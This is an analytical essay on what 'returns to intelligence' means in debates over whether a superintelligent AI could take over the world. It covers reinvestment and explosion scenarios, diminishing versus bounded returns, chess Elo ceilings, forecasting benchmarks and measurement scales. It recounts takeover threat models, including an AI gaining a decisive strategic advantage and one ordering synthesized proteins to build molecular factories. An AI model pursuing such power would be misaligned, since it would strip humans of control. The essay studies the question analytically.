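# Defining and measuring returns to intelligence in questions of strategic power

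## What "returns to intelligence" means and why it matters for power

Returns to intelligence are the improvement in an outcome from applying more intelligence to it. The phrase follows economists' use of "returns" to land, labour or schooling. It appears most often in arguments over whether a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the world from humans. Participants disagree sharply about how much being smarter helps.

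One side holds that a large enough lead in intelligence outweighs everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) breaks Bostrom's case into separate propositions. The first is that a system with enough intelligence relative to other systems will gain a decisive advantage and determine the fate of the world. Such a machine would outmanoeuvre humanity regardless of humanity's numbers, money or weapons.

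The other side holds that extra intelligence soon stops helping. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the economist Noah Smith in the newsletter Noahpinion (2026), compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since further work changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in many areas people already perform close to the limit set by randomness. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting elections. The dispute has continued as AI has improved. Smith reports that an AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, but observes that commuting, office work and employment look much as they did before.

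### Intelligence, outcomes and the return

Psychologists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed many of them in *Universal Intelligence* and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment, in this definition, is any task that responds to the agent's actions and gives a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player eventually notices when they are biased and changes the guess.

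Their formal measure adds up such results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, but questions of power require only the general idea, so the working definition of intelligence here is a single score for skill at reaching goals across many tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a similar definition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He equates intelligence with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires the agent to find its solutions using few resources.

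If intelligence is defined as success in reaching one's goals, more intelligence brings more power by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once offered such a definition in conversation, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that this definition treats intelligence and power as the same thing.

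The solution is to measure intelligence separately from its results. Let x be an agent's score when every agent has the same tasks, starting position and means, and let f(x) be what an agent with that score achieves in a particular setting. A president may achieve more than a clerk with the same x, because the president has an office, a budget and an army. Legg and Hutter's measure fits this scheme, since every agent faces the same environments from the same start. Patel's example fits it too. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, which is a high x with a low f(x) if the outcome is personal wealth. If the outcome is Britain's industrial strength, his f(x) is much higher.

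Distinguishing x from f(x) makes the different senses of "return" easy to state. Suppose a delivery firm tries route planners of different skill while keeping the same vans and drivers.

| Planner's score x | Parcels delivered per day f(x) | Gain over the previous score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | – |
| 11 | 140 | 40 |
| 12 | 160 | 20 |
| 13 | 170 | 10 |

The marginal return is the gain from one more unit of intelligence at a given level. It is 40 parcels at a score of 10 but only 10 parcels at a score of 12. On a smooth curve, it is the slope, f′(x). The total return between two levels a and b is the gain f(b) − f(a), which is 70 parcels between scores of 10 and 13. The average return is that gain divided by the number of units, (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a), or about 23 parcels per point. All of these figures are correct, so two people can disagree about the same firm because one is citing the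 marginal return of 10 and the other the total return of 70.

The outcome at stake in the AI debate is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to his book, describes this as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". An actor either has an advantage of this size or lacks it, and whether it does depends on the strength of everyone else. The natural f(x) is therefore the probability that an actor with intelligence x gains this advantage. The advantage also has to belong to a single actor. Grace points out that all the running copies of an AI could together be more capable than the whole of humanity and still not hold such an advantage, because the copies might work for different owners.

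### Making more intelligence and making use of it

"Returns to intelligence" can refer to two questions. The first is whether an AI can use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, then use that improvement to improve itself again. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this process could become a runaway "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky recast Good's idea as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and explained it using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction dies out if k is below one. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

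Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration, without claiming that minds behave like uranium, and sorts opinions about AI by the k they imply:

- **k below one, the "intelligence fizzle".** On most problems, each equal step in performance costs several times more computing than the last, so an investment of work w returns only about log(w). If w is a million, the first round returns 13.8 (taking natural logarithms). Adding that back to w and trying again raises the return by roughly 0.00001.
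- **k just above one, the "intelligence combustion".** Clever people have reinvested their discoveries for generations, and the world economy has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate. AI joins in and growth speeds up by degrees, with no single system counting for much beside billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes a view of roughly this sort to the economist Robin Hanson.
- **k well above one, the "intelligence explosion".** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before. Human beings, moreover, could never spend the proceeds of science on larger or faster brains. An AI could, and its growth should be far steeper than ours.

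Suppose a first improvement adds an amount g to intelligence, and each later round adds k times what the previous round added. If k is below one, the total gain never exceeds g / (1 − k), however many rounds there are. If k is one or more, the total grows without limit as the rounds continue.

The other question, that of f(x), is how far intelligence, however an agent acquired it, translates into outcomes and power. Answering the first question does not settle this one. If an AI redesigned itself to be smarter than any mind in history, a careful child could still draw with it at tic-tac-toe. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue never redesigned itself, yet it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

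The answers to the two questions can differ by any amount. A machine with k = 2 doubles its intelligence each round, going from 1 to 1,024 in ten rounds. If the outcome is f(x) = 2 − 1/x, where x is intelligence, this thousandfold rise does not quite double the outcome. A machine with k = ½, a clear case of the fizzle, starts at 1, gains ½, then ¼, and so on, and can never reach 2. But if the outcome is f(x) = x¹⁰, ten rounds multiply it about a thousand times.

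Yudkowsky's scenarios sometimes conflate the two questions, which is one reason readers do too. In the fizzle scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In the explosion scenario, the AI learns to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and ends up with molecular factories. Both claims concern what intelligence can do once it exists, not k, and either could be wrong even if the estimate of k were right. AI systems have since learned to predict protein structures very well, but this has not led to molecular factories.

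Benthall's critique, by contrast, concerns reinvestment. It uses Bostrom's equation for self-improvement, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. The point is fair, but Benthall does not examine conversion, because he provisionally accepts that a sufficient lead in intelligence is decisive. A machine that human engineers made very intelligent through slow, ordinary research would raise the same question about power.

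The questions overlap at one point. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* observes that how much AI contributes to its own development depends on how intelligence relates to productivity. Progress in AI research is one of many outcomes that intelligence can affect, and reinvestment occurs when that progress increases intelligence in turn. A finding about returns in AI research need not hold for votes, territory or ammunition.

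### What a claim about returns has to fix

A claim such as "the returns to intelligence are small" is neither true nor false until we specify the unit of intelligence, the outcome, the opponent or other comparison, the part of the returns curve, and the other resources and time available.

The usual unit for people is IQ, which is poorly suited to machines. IQ originally compared ages, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. Either way, as Legg and Hutter stress, the number ranks a person against a group. Chollet rightly mocks the idea that a future AI will have "10,000 IQ", since that score would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, a rank in a population that has never existed. A claim about machines needs some other unit, such as an error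 rate or a rating of playing strength.

The return to cognitive ability depends on which outcome is measured, even with one test and one population. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani matched the ability scores of Swedish military conscripts to their tax records. The scores predicted income from capital almost three times as well as they predicted earnings from work, and a substantial difference remained after allowing for education, occupation, savings, inheritance and parents' background. These are correlations, and some of the gap may have causes that the records do not capture.

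The comparison matters because some outcomes depend on a rival and others do not. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the research group AI Impacts estimates that a fork is already about 95 per cent as good as it can be, so a brilliant designer could add almost nothing. It also gives the example of a brilliant prosecutor, who can gain a great deal against an ordinary defence lawyer but not much against an equally brilliant one. The choice of rival matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent. Comparing AI with an unaided chess player leads to a different conclusion, which is correct for chess.

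Evidence about one part of the curve may be of little use for predicting another. AI Impacts cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and takes this as a sign that intelligence is not an overwhelming advantage. These estimates cover only the range from ordinary to gifted people. They don't show whether the curve flattens, continues or steepens beyond the most capable humans, which surely varies from task to task. The post *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* is more careful than most, specifying that its doubts about reinvestment apply "around and immediately beyond the human cognitive capability frontier".

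Finally, what intelligence can achieve depends on other inputs. AI Impacts imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered, built and organised. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence" with such complementary inputs in mind. One of these is time. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A group's size also matters. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion below it that even then the team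 would produce only a modest fraction of total output.

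## Diminishing marginal returns are not the same as small total returns

The most common argument against a decisive AI advantage begins with diminishing returns. It runs as follows:

1. Marginal returns to intelligence diminish, so each extra unit helps less than the one before.
2. The total gain still available above the human level is therefore small.
3. No AI can therefore gain a large advantage over people.

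Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because shrinking gains can add up to a small total or an unlimited one. The argument works only if we also assume that headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance, is small.

The delivery firm's planners added 40, 20 and then 10 parcels a day. If each further point of skill adds half as much as the last, the next gains are 5 and 2.5 parcels, and the firm never quite reaches 180 a day. If the nth gain is instead 40/n, the gains are 40, 20, 13.3, 10, 8 and so on. These also diminish, and the first two match the original figures, but their sum has no upper limit. The sum grows so slowly that the planner would need more than three billion extra points of skill to get the firm to 1,000 parcels a day, so an unlimited total does not guarantee a large gain in practice.

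### Two curves that both flatten

The same contrast appears on smooth curves. Returns diminish whether f(x) = ln x or f(x) = 1 − 1/x, but the outcome has no ceiling in the first case and can never exceed 1 in the second.

| Intelligence x | log x | Marginal return (1/x) | 1 − 1/x | Marginal return (1/x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
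| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

The two curves have the same height and slope at x = 1, so someone who measured only the outcome and the marginal return there could not tell them apart. Beyond that point, the logarithm gains another 2.30 with each tenfold rise in intelligence, while the bounded curve gains 0.9 from the first tenfold rise, 0.09 from the second and 0.009 from the third.

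On any such curve, the headroom above the human level h is the sum of all the marginal returns beyond it:

headroom = ∫ f′(x) dx, taken from x = h upward without limit

If the marginal return to intelligence at level x is 1/x^p, the total return remaining above level h is infinite when p is 1 or less, and equals h^(1−p) / (p − 1) when p is greater than 1. Total returns are logarithmic at p = 1 and have a ceiling at any p above 1. A person at x = 10 has covered about a fifth of the distance from the return at x = 1 to that ceiling if p = 1.1, and nine tenths of it if p = 2.

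Where humans stand on the curve matters as much as its shape. If the best humans are at x = 1 on the curve 1 − 1/x, an AI ten times as intelligent would capture 90 per cent of the remaining gains. If they are at x = 100, even an AI a million times as intelligent could gain no more than 0.01. The vertical scale matters as well. Going from x = 1 to x = 10 gains 900 on the curve 1,000 × (1 − 1/x), which has a ceiling, but only 2.30 on log x, which has none.

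Step 1 is false for some tasks. For example, a thief who gets one attempt at a safe with 16 equally likely combinations has a 6.25 per cent chance of opening it. Each yes-or-no clue halves the remaining possibilities, so the thief's chance rises to 12.5, 25, 50 and finally 100 per cent. Each clue raises the chance by more than the one before, until the thief knows the combination and further clues add nothing.

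Step 3 also has a gap, because a small remaining gain can still matter a great deal. Suppose an agent carries out a plan in stages, a mistake at any stage ruins the plan, and the chance of getting each stage right is 1 − 1/x. At x = 100, the agent can attempt about 10 stages and keep a 90 per cent chance of overall success. At x = 1,000, it can attempt about 105. The rise from 0.99 to 0.999, which looks negligible in the table, therefore makes plans about ten times as long feasible. Real planners can often notice and repair their mistakes, which weakens the effect.

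### Evidence from exceptionally intelligent people

Some sceptics of a sudden intelligence explosion ("foom") defend a stronger version of step 1. They hold that marginal returns decay faster than linearly, perhaps exponentially, both when developers turn computing power into cognitive ability and when an agent turns that ability into results in the world.

If gains shrink exponentially, their total is finite. When the next gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, all future gains add up to g / (1 − r). This is 2g if r is 0.5, but 100g if r is 0.99. Without an estimate of r, we can't rule out large future gains just because returns decay exponentially.

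The sceptics' evidence comes from the top of the human range. People three standard deviations above average in general cognitive ability (an IQ of about 145) are far more capable than the median person, but people at six standard deviations (about 190) do not seem to surpass that group by nearly as much. The sceptics also doubt that a person at twelve standard deviations could have taken over the world during most of human history, or that a human mind in a chimpanzee's body would easily take over a troop.

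Their critics reply that almost nobody is six standard deviations above the mean. If ability follows a bell curve, roughly ten million living people are more than three standard deviations above it, and about eight are more than six. Suppose that ten people with an IQ of 190 are all certain to reach the top of their fields, while each of ten million people with an IQ of 145 has one chance in 100,000. Then 100 of the 110 people at the top have the lower IQ. The extra 45 points multiply a person's chances by 100,000, but an observer who looked only at the people at the top would conclude that they hardly help.

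No one knows who the eight people are, either. Test designers have far too few cases to calibrate the IQ scale that far out. When Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, the world probably had one or two people at that level, and their most likely occupation was peasant farming.

The sceptics reasonably reply that if small numbers were the whole explanation, the pattern should be similar in every field. Leading scientists and chess players seem to average more than three standard deviations above the mean, whereas self-made billionaires and politicians do not. Their critics dispute the facts, citing the university admission test scores of Bill Gates and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. This evidence is too thin to settle much, but it is compatible with returns that flatten earlier in business and politics than in physics.

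Even good data on such people would cover only the range of human brains. The fastest sprinters differ by hundredths of a second because human bodies are close to their limits, but a car can go much faster than any of them. To estimate how far performance could rise above the human level, we need tasks on which a non-human system has already beaten humans, or on which we can work out what perfect performance would be.

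### The ceiling in chess

Chess meets both conditions. Computers play it better than people do, and perfect play exists, since in every position at least one move leads to the best result the position allows. Players compare their strength by Elo rating, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player d points weaker than the opponent should take this share of the points:

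1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent of the available game points, and a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1.

The computer scientist Ed Felten estimated the distance to the ceiling in January 2018, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Suppose a player chooses a wrong move 1 per cent of the time and a game lasts 50 moves. The player then makes one mistake every two games, and Felten assumes for simplicity that half the games contain none. Against a perfect opponent, the player scores evenly in the faultless games and at worst loses all the others. That gives at least 25 per cent of the points, which corresponds to a rating no more than about 200 points below perfection. (Strictly, 0.99⁵⁰ or about 60 per cent of the games would be faultless, which shrinks the gap to about 145 points.)

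Research by Ken Regan, who studies errors in chess, suggested that perfect play would have an Elo rating of about 3600. Felten put the leading program, Stockfish, at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so Felten expected their Elo ratings to level off within a few years. He defended the use of Elo against some readers' objections.

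These estimates date from 2018 and may place the ceiling too low. The error rate comes from games against imperfect opponents, and a perfect opponent might steer the game towards positions where mistakes are more common. A correspondence chess master who commented on Princeton CITP's post thought AlphaZero's new style of play had already undermined the idea that programs were close to perfection. The commenter suggested testing engines on positions with seven or fewer pieces, all of which computers have solved. Researchers could make the engines play these positions without access to the solutions and count the errors.

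Chess engines now beat people by a larger margin than when they first overtook them. According to Scott Alexander's August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a one-pawn handicap was at first enough to put the best humans back ahead, but it now takes about 2.4 pawns. Top human play must therefore fall at least that far short of perfection. The latest gains took engines somewhat longer, but Alexander thinks it is too early to call this a plateau.

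Regan's ceiling also shows that the remaining room for improvement is a poor guide to who wins. Beginners rate around 700 and the best humans around 2850. If perfection is 3600, the best humans have covered about three quarters of the distance from beginner to perfect play. Yet against a perfect player they would be 750 points behind, and should expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games. The ceiling limits engines too, since two nearly perfect players will mostly draw, and more intelligence will not help either of them.

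Even after centuries of study by highly motivated people, the remaining gap in chess was therefore large enough to decide almost every game. In war and politics, participants can also invent weapons, recruit allies and hide what they are doing, so there is more to discover than in chess, and people have probably missed more. Luck also matters more, and it is the basis of the best-known argument that headroom outside games is small.

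### Irreducible error in forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception. In the passage Smith quotes in Noahpinion, they argue that human limitations matter as much as they do in chess in relatively few real tasks. They call the limit set by randomness "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid. Their prediction about elections compares AI with trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools.

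The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, makes the idea exact. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If an event has a 90 per cent chance, the lowest possible expected score is 0.09. A forecaster who says 80 per cent has an expected score of 0.10, so a rival who knows the true probability can do only 0.01 better.

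However, q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a set of elections look like coin tosses to everyone who reads the public polls, so their floor is 0.25. A better analyst finds a way to sort the elections into two equal groups, one in which the government wins 80 per cent of the time and one in which it wins 20 per cent. The analyst's floor is 0.16. Much of the apparent randomness was ignorance, but nobody could have known that from the polls alone.

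This makes it hard to measure headroom from existing forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI forecasters, lists Brier scores of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It estimates that even a skilled agent can improve on a busy prediction market by only 0.01 to 0.03. It calls this margin intrinsically small because such markets are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time.

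But well-calibrated forecasts can still have a lot of room for improvement. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who answered 33 per cent to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but would have had a poor score of 0.22. Calibration does not measure how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, which is what matters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about a million forecasts. It reports that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events occurred, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts in those areas could be improved by correcting the bias, and forecasts in the other areas may also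 have room for improvement, because the match shows only that they were well calibrated.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, makes a better case for a low ceiling. The markets' typical error was only 3 per cent smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football, and 6 per cent smaller for film takings. If crowds with money at stake can hardly improve on a crude formula, perhaps little further improvement is possible.

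Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that sports leagues deliberately make results unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams and found that the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander's second point is harder to answer. In the football data, the gap between always guessing 50 per cent and the best human forecasts was 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, it is 0.13. People have already removed three times as much uncertainty from these questions as from the football games, so a limit taken from sport doesn't apply to geopolitics.

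Alexander then tries to estimate the ceiling. On a scale where Metaculus's professional forecasters score 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and perfect foresight 100, Alexander uses three analogies with past improvements to estimate that the best possible AI would score 56, 65 or 85. The highest figure assumes that top forecasters are as far from their limit as top chess players are from theirs. By Alexander's conversion, if a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will happen, AIs with these scores would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. Alexander admits that these are guesses, and an AI did some of the arithmetic. The estimates still illustrate moderate headroom, meaning a real improvement in judgement that falls well short of perfect foresight.

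### AI against the best human forecasters

Metaculus provides the most useful comparison between people and AI because it collects fresh human forecasts for each tournament. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the questions that the bots also faced. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

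The latest figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published on December 1. The last column converts each score into the approximate shortfall in the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome.

| Tournament | Score of the top bots against the professionals | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
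| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individuals are still human. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

A second comparison, in July, had a similar result but weaker evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024, and used statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions.

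Besides objecting to the old baseline, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating, although teams usually do better. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

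Copying matters for headroom because a forecaster that copies the market price can do about as well as the market without showing whether anyone could do better. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. At least 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

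Some forecasters seem to beat prices elsewhere. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 US Senate races on the day before the November election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better), if the Democrat is counted as the winner of the undecided race in Alaska. The difference of 0.015 is within the range described as possible in *Foresight Arena*. But Senate races tend to swing together, and the superforecasters had been more confident of Democratic wins in several close states, so their lead may reflect a single correct judgement about the national mood.

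Stories of trading profits support the same conclusion. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) repeats a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, so the account is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts could have been.

For now the results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has matched trained human teams but not meaningfully beaten them. But the results would look the same at this point if AI were about to pass the human level. The bots closed nearly all of an 18 per cent gap in about a year, and a few more tournaments should show whether they go on to pass the human teams.

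There is some reason to expect AI forecasters to keep improving. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdraws that view and notes that AI forecasters still have fixable faults, such as failing to open web pages that people can read. A system that matches professionals despite such faults can probably still improve. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the inference seems sound.

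For strategy, the likely benefit is a modest gain in accuracy on each question, but a planner who makes thousands of decisions could benefit thousands of times. Tournaments also supply the questions, so they do not measure the ability to notice that a question needs asking, which is much of the skill in practice. In 2018, for example, few people thought to ask about a coronavirus pandemic.

### Hurricanes and chaos

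Chaos is another reason to think headroom is small. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future, even without randomness. An essay in Lawfare applies this to the hope that AI could serve as an oracle for governments. It cites the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who named the butterfly effect and concluded that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent."

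A simple model of chaos gives diminishing returns without a ceiling. If errors double every d days, a forecast remains useful for

d × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

days. With d = 2 and a starting error 1/64 of what is tolerable, the forecast is good for 12 days. Halving the starting error extends it to 14 days, and halving it again to 16. This is the logarithmic curve, with each extra day costing more precision than the last. The real atmosphere is probably less generous, because errors in its small-scale features grow faster than errors in large ones, and this may impose a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

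Forecasters had not reached that limit for hurricanes. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives people in a storm's path an extra day's warning. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that in the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, and predicted storms' strength about as well.

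These gains came in a field with decades of research, large budgets and daily feedback, against expert forecasters with powerful computers. If that field still had this much room for improvement, we should be wary of assuming that diplomacy and military planning have none, since feedback there is rarer and people track results less carefully. The gain was also limited to one more day of lead time, and the storms remain unpredictable weeks ahead.

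A hostile government is harder to predict than a storm because it may conceal its plans and change them after learning what others forecast. But a political party can influence the election it is trying to predict, whereas forecasters can't steer a hurricane. The party can move money and volunteers to the closest districts, and it gains from doing this well even if the final result remains uncertain. Irreducible error limits how well anyone can foresee events, but forecasting scores don't measure how well an intelligent actor could change them.

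## How the choice of units changes the curve

Any claim that returns to intelligence diminish assumes a scale on which equal steps represent equal differences in intelligence, but many scales only rank agents. The delivery firm's planners scored 10, 11, 12 and 13, and each extra point added fewer parcels than the last. If those scores only rank the planners, any other four increasing numbers would work just as well.

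| Parcels delivered per day | Original score | Relabelling A | Relabelling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 140 | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| 160 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 170 | 13 | 17 | 20.5 |
| Gain per point | 40, 20, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 5, 10, 20 |

The planners and their parcels are the same in every column, but returns diminish on the original scores, stay constant under A and increase under B.

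The bend in a rising curve depends on how we number intelligence, because rescoring the agents can turn the curve into any other rising curve that covers the same range of outcomes. Suppose an agent with score x achieves the outcome f(x), and we want the outcomes to follow another such curve, g. We give each agent the new score u = g⁻¹(f(x)), which is the score at which g produces the outcome the agent actually achieves. The agents stay in the same order, and the outcome plotted against u is exactly g.

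### What each kind of scale allows

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes they can undergo without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives examples. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, is ordinal. A higher number means a harder mineral, but the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 8 and 9, so any change that preserves the order loses no information. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal gaps are equal amounts but the zero is arbitrary, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. We can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting to Fahrenheit. Kelvin, length and mass are ratio scales, which have a true zero, so we can only multiply them by a positive number.

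A claim that returns diminish needs at least an interval scale. Replacing the score x with u = ax + b, where a is positive, divides every slope by a, so a curve that bends downward still bends downward. A claim about percentages needs a ratio scale. If two agents score 100 and 110, the second scores 10 per cent higher, but moving the zero so that they score 200 and 210 reduces the difference to 5 per cent.

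Stevens later added absolute scales, such as counts and probabilities, which allow no change to their values, so we cannot relabel a 75 per cent chance of winning as 90 per cent.

### Computing power, money and IQ

Computing power is on a ratio scale, since we can count operations and zero means none. But it is an input to intelligence, so a curve of results against computing power combines the effect of computing power on ability with the effect of ability on results. The curve may flatten because each further unit of ability takes more computing power to produce, even if each unit adds as much to results as the last.

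Researchers often use the logarithm of computing power rather than the raw amount, so that each equal step on the axis multiplies computing power by the same factor. If a tenfold rise always adds one point to some outcome, the curve is straight on the logarithmic scale. On the raw scale it flattens, because each point requires ten times as much additional computing power as the one before. The logarithm is useful for forecasting a period in which computing power multiplies every year, but someone who has to pay for the computing needs the raw amount.

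*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) gives some evidence that the logarithm is also a good scale for ability. AI scores on many tests rise along an S-shaped curve when plotted against log computing power, and an index that combines many tests into one number per model rises in line with log computing power. However, the index is built on the assumption that a model's chance of success on each test is an S-shaped function of its ability. The data support the idea that one number per model predicts performance on many tests, but the spacing between models' numbers comes partly from that assumption.

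Money is also measured on a ratio scale, and it lets us compare spending on intelligence with spending on anything else. But a dollar buys more intelligence as chips and algorithms improve, so a graph of past spending against past results mixes movement along the curve with shifts in the curve itself.

IQ has a different problem, because it records only a person's rank in a population. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of people gets 115, and someone who does better than 98 per cent gets 130. Suppose the people at 100, 115 and 130 can solve 8, 12 and 16 problems an hour. If they could solve 8, 16 and 32 instead, their ranks, and therefore their scores, would be the same. Equal steps in IQ might therefore represent equal additions to ability, equal multiples of it, or neither.

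Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations* describes intelligence as "usefully assessed on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". It also notes that psychologists seldom need a true zero, so an IQ of 140 does not mean 40 per cent more intelligence than an IQ of 100. The estimates of income per IQ point that AI Impacts cites still show what people at different ranks earn, but a straight line between IQ and income would not show that returns to ability are constant, because equal differences in IQ may not be equal differences in ability.

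### Felten's chess graph

In early January 2018, Ed Felten used computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion in a post on the CITP blog. Computing power had grown by about 60 per cent a year for decades, and chess algorithms had improved exponentially too. But the Elo ratings of chess programs, which Felten called the natural measure of playing skill, had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years.

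Felten then supposed that designing better machines is like playing chess, so that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Its intelligence at time T would then be roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Felten had studied the theory of how much computing different problems require, and found such diminishing returns very plausible. He concluded that those who predicted an explosion had the burden of explaining why machine design would be different.

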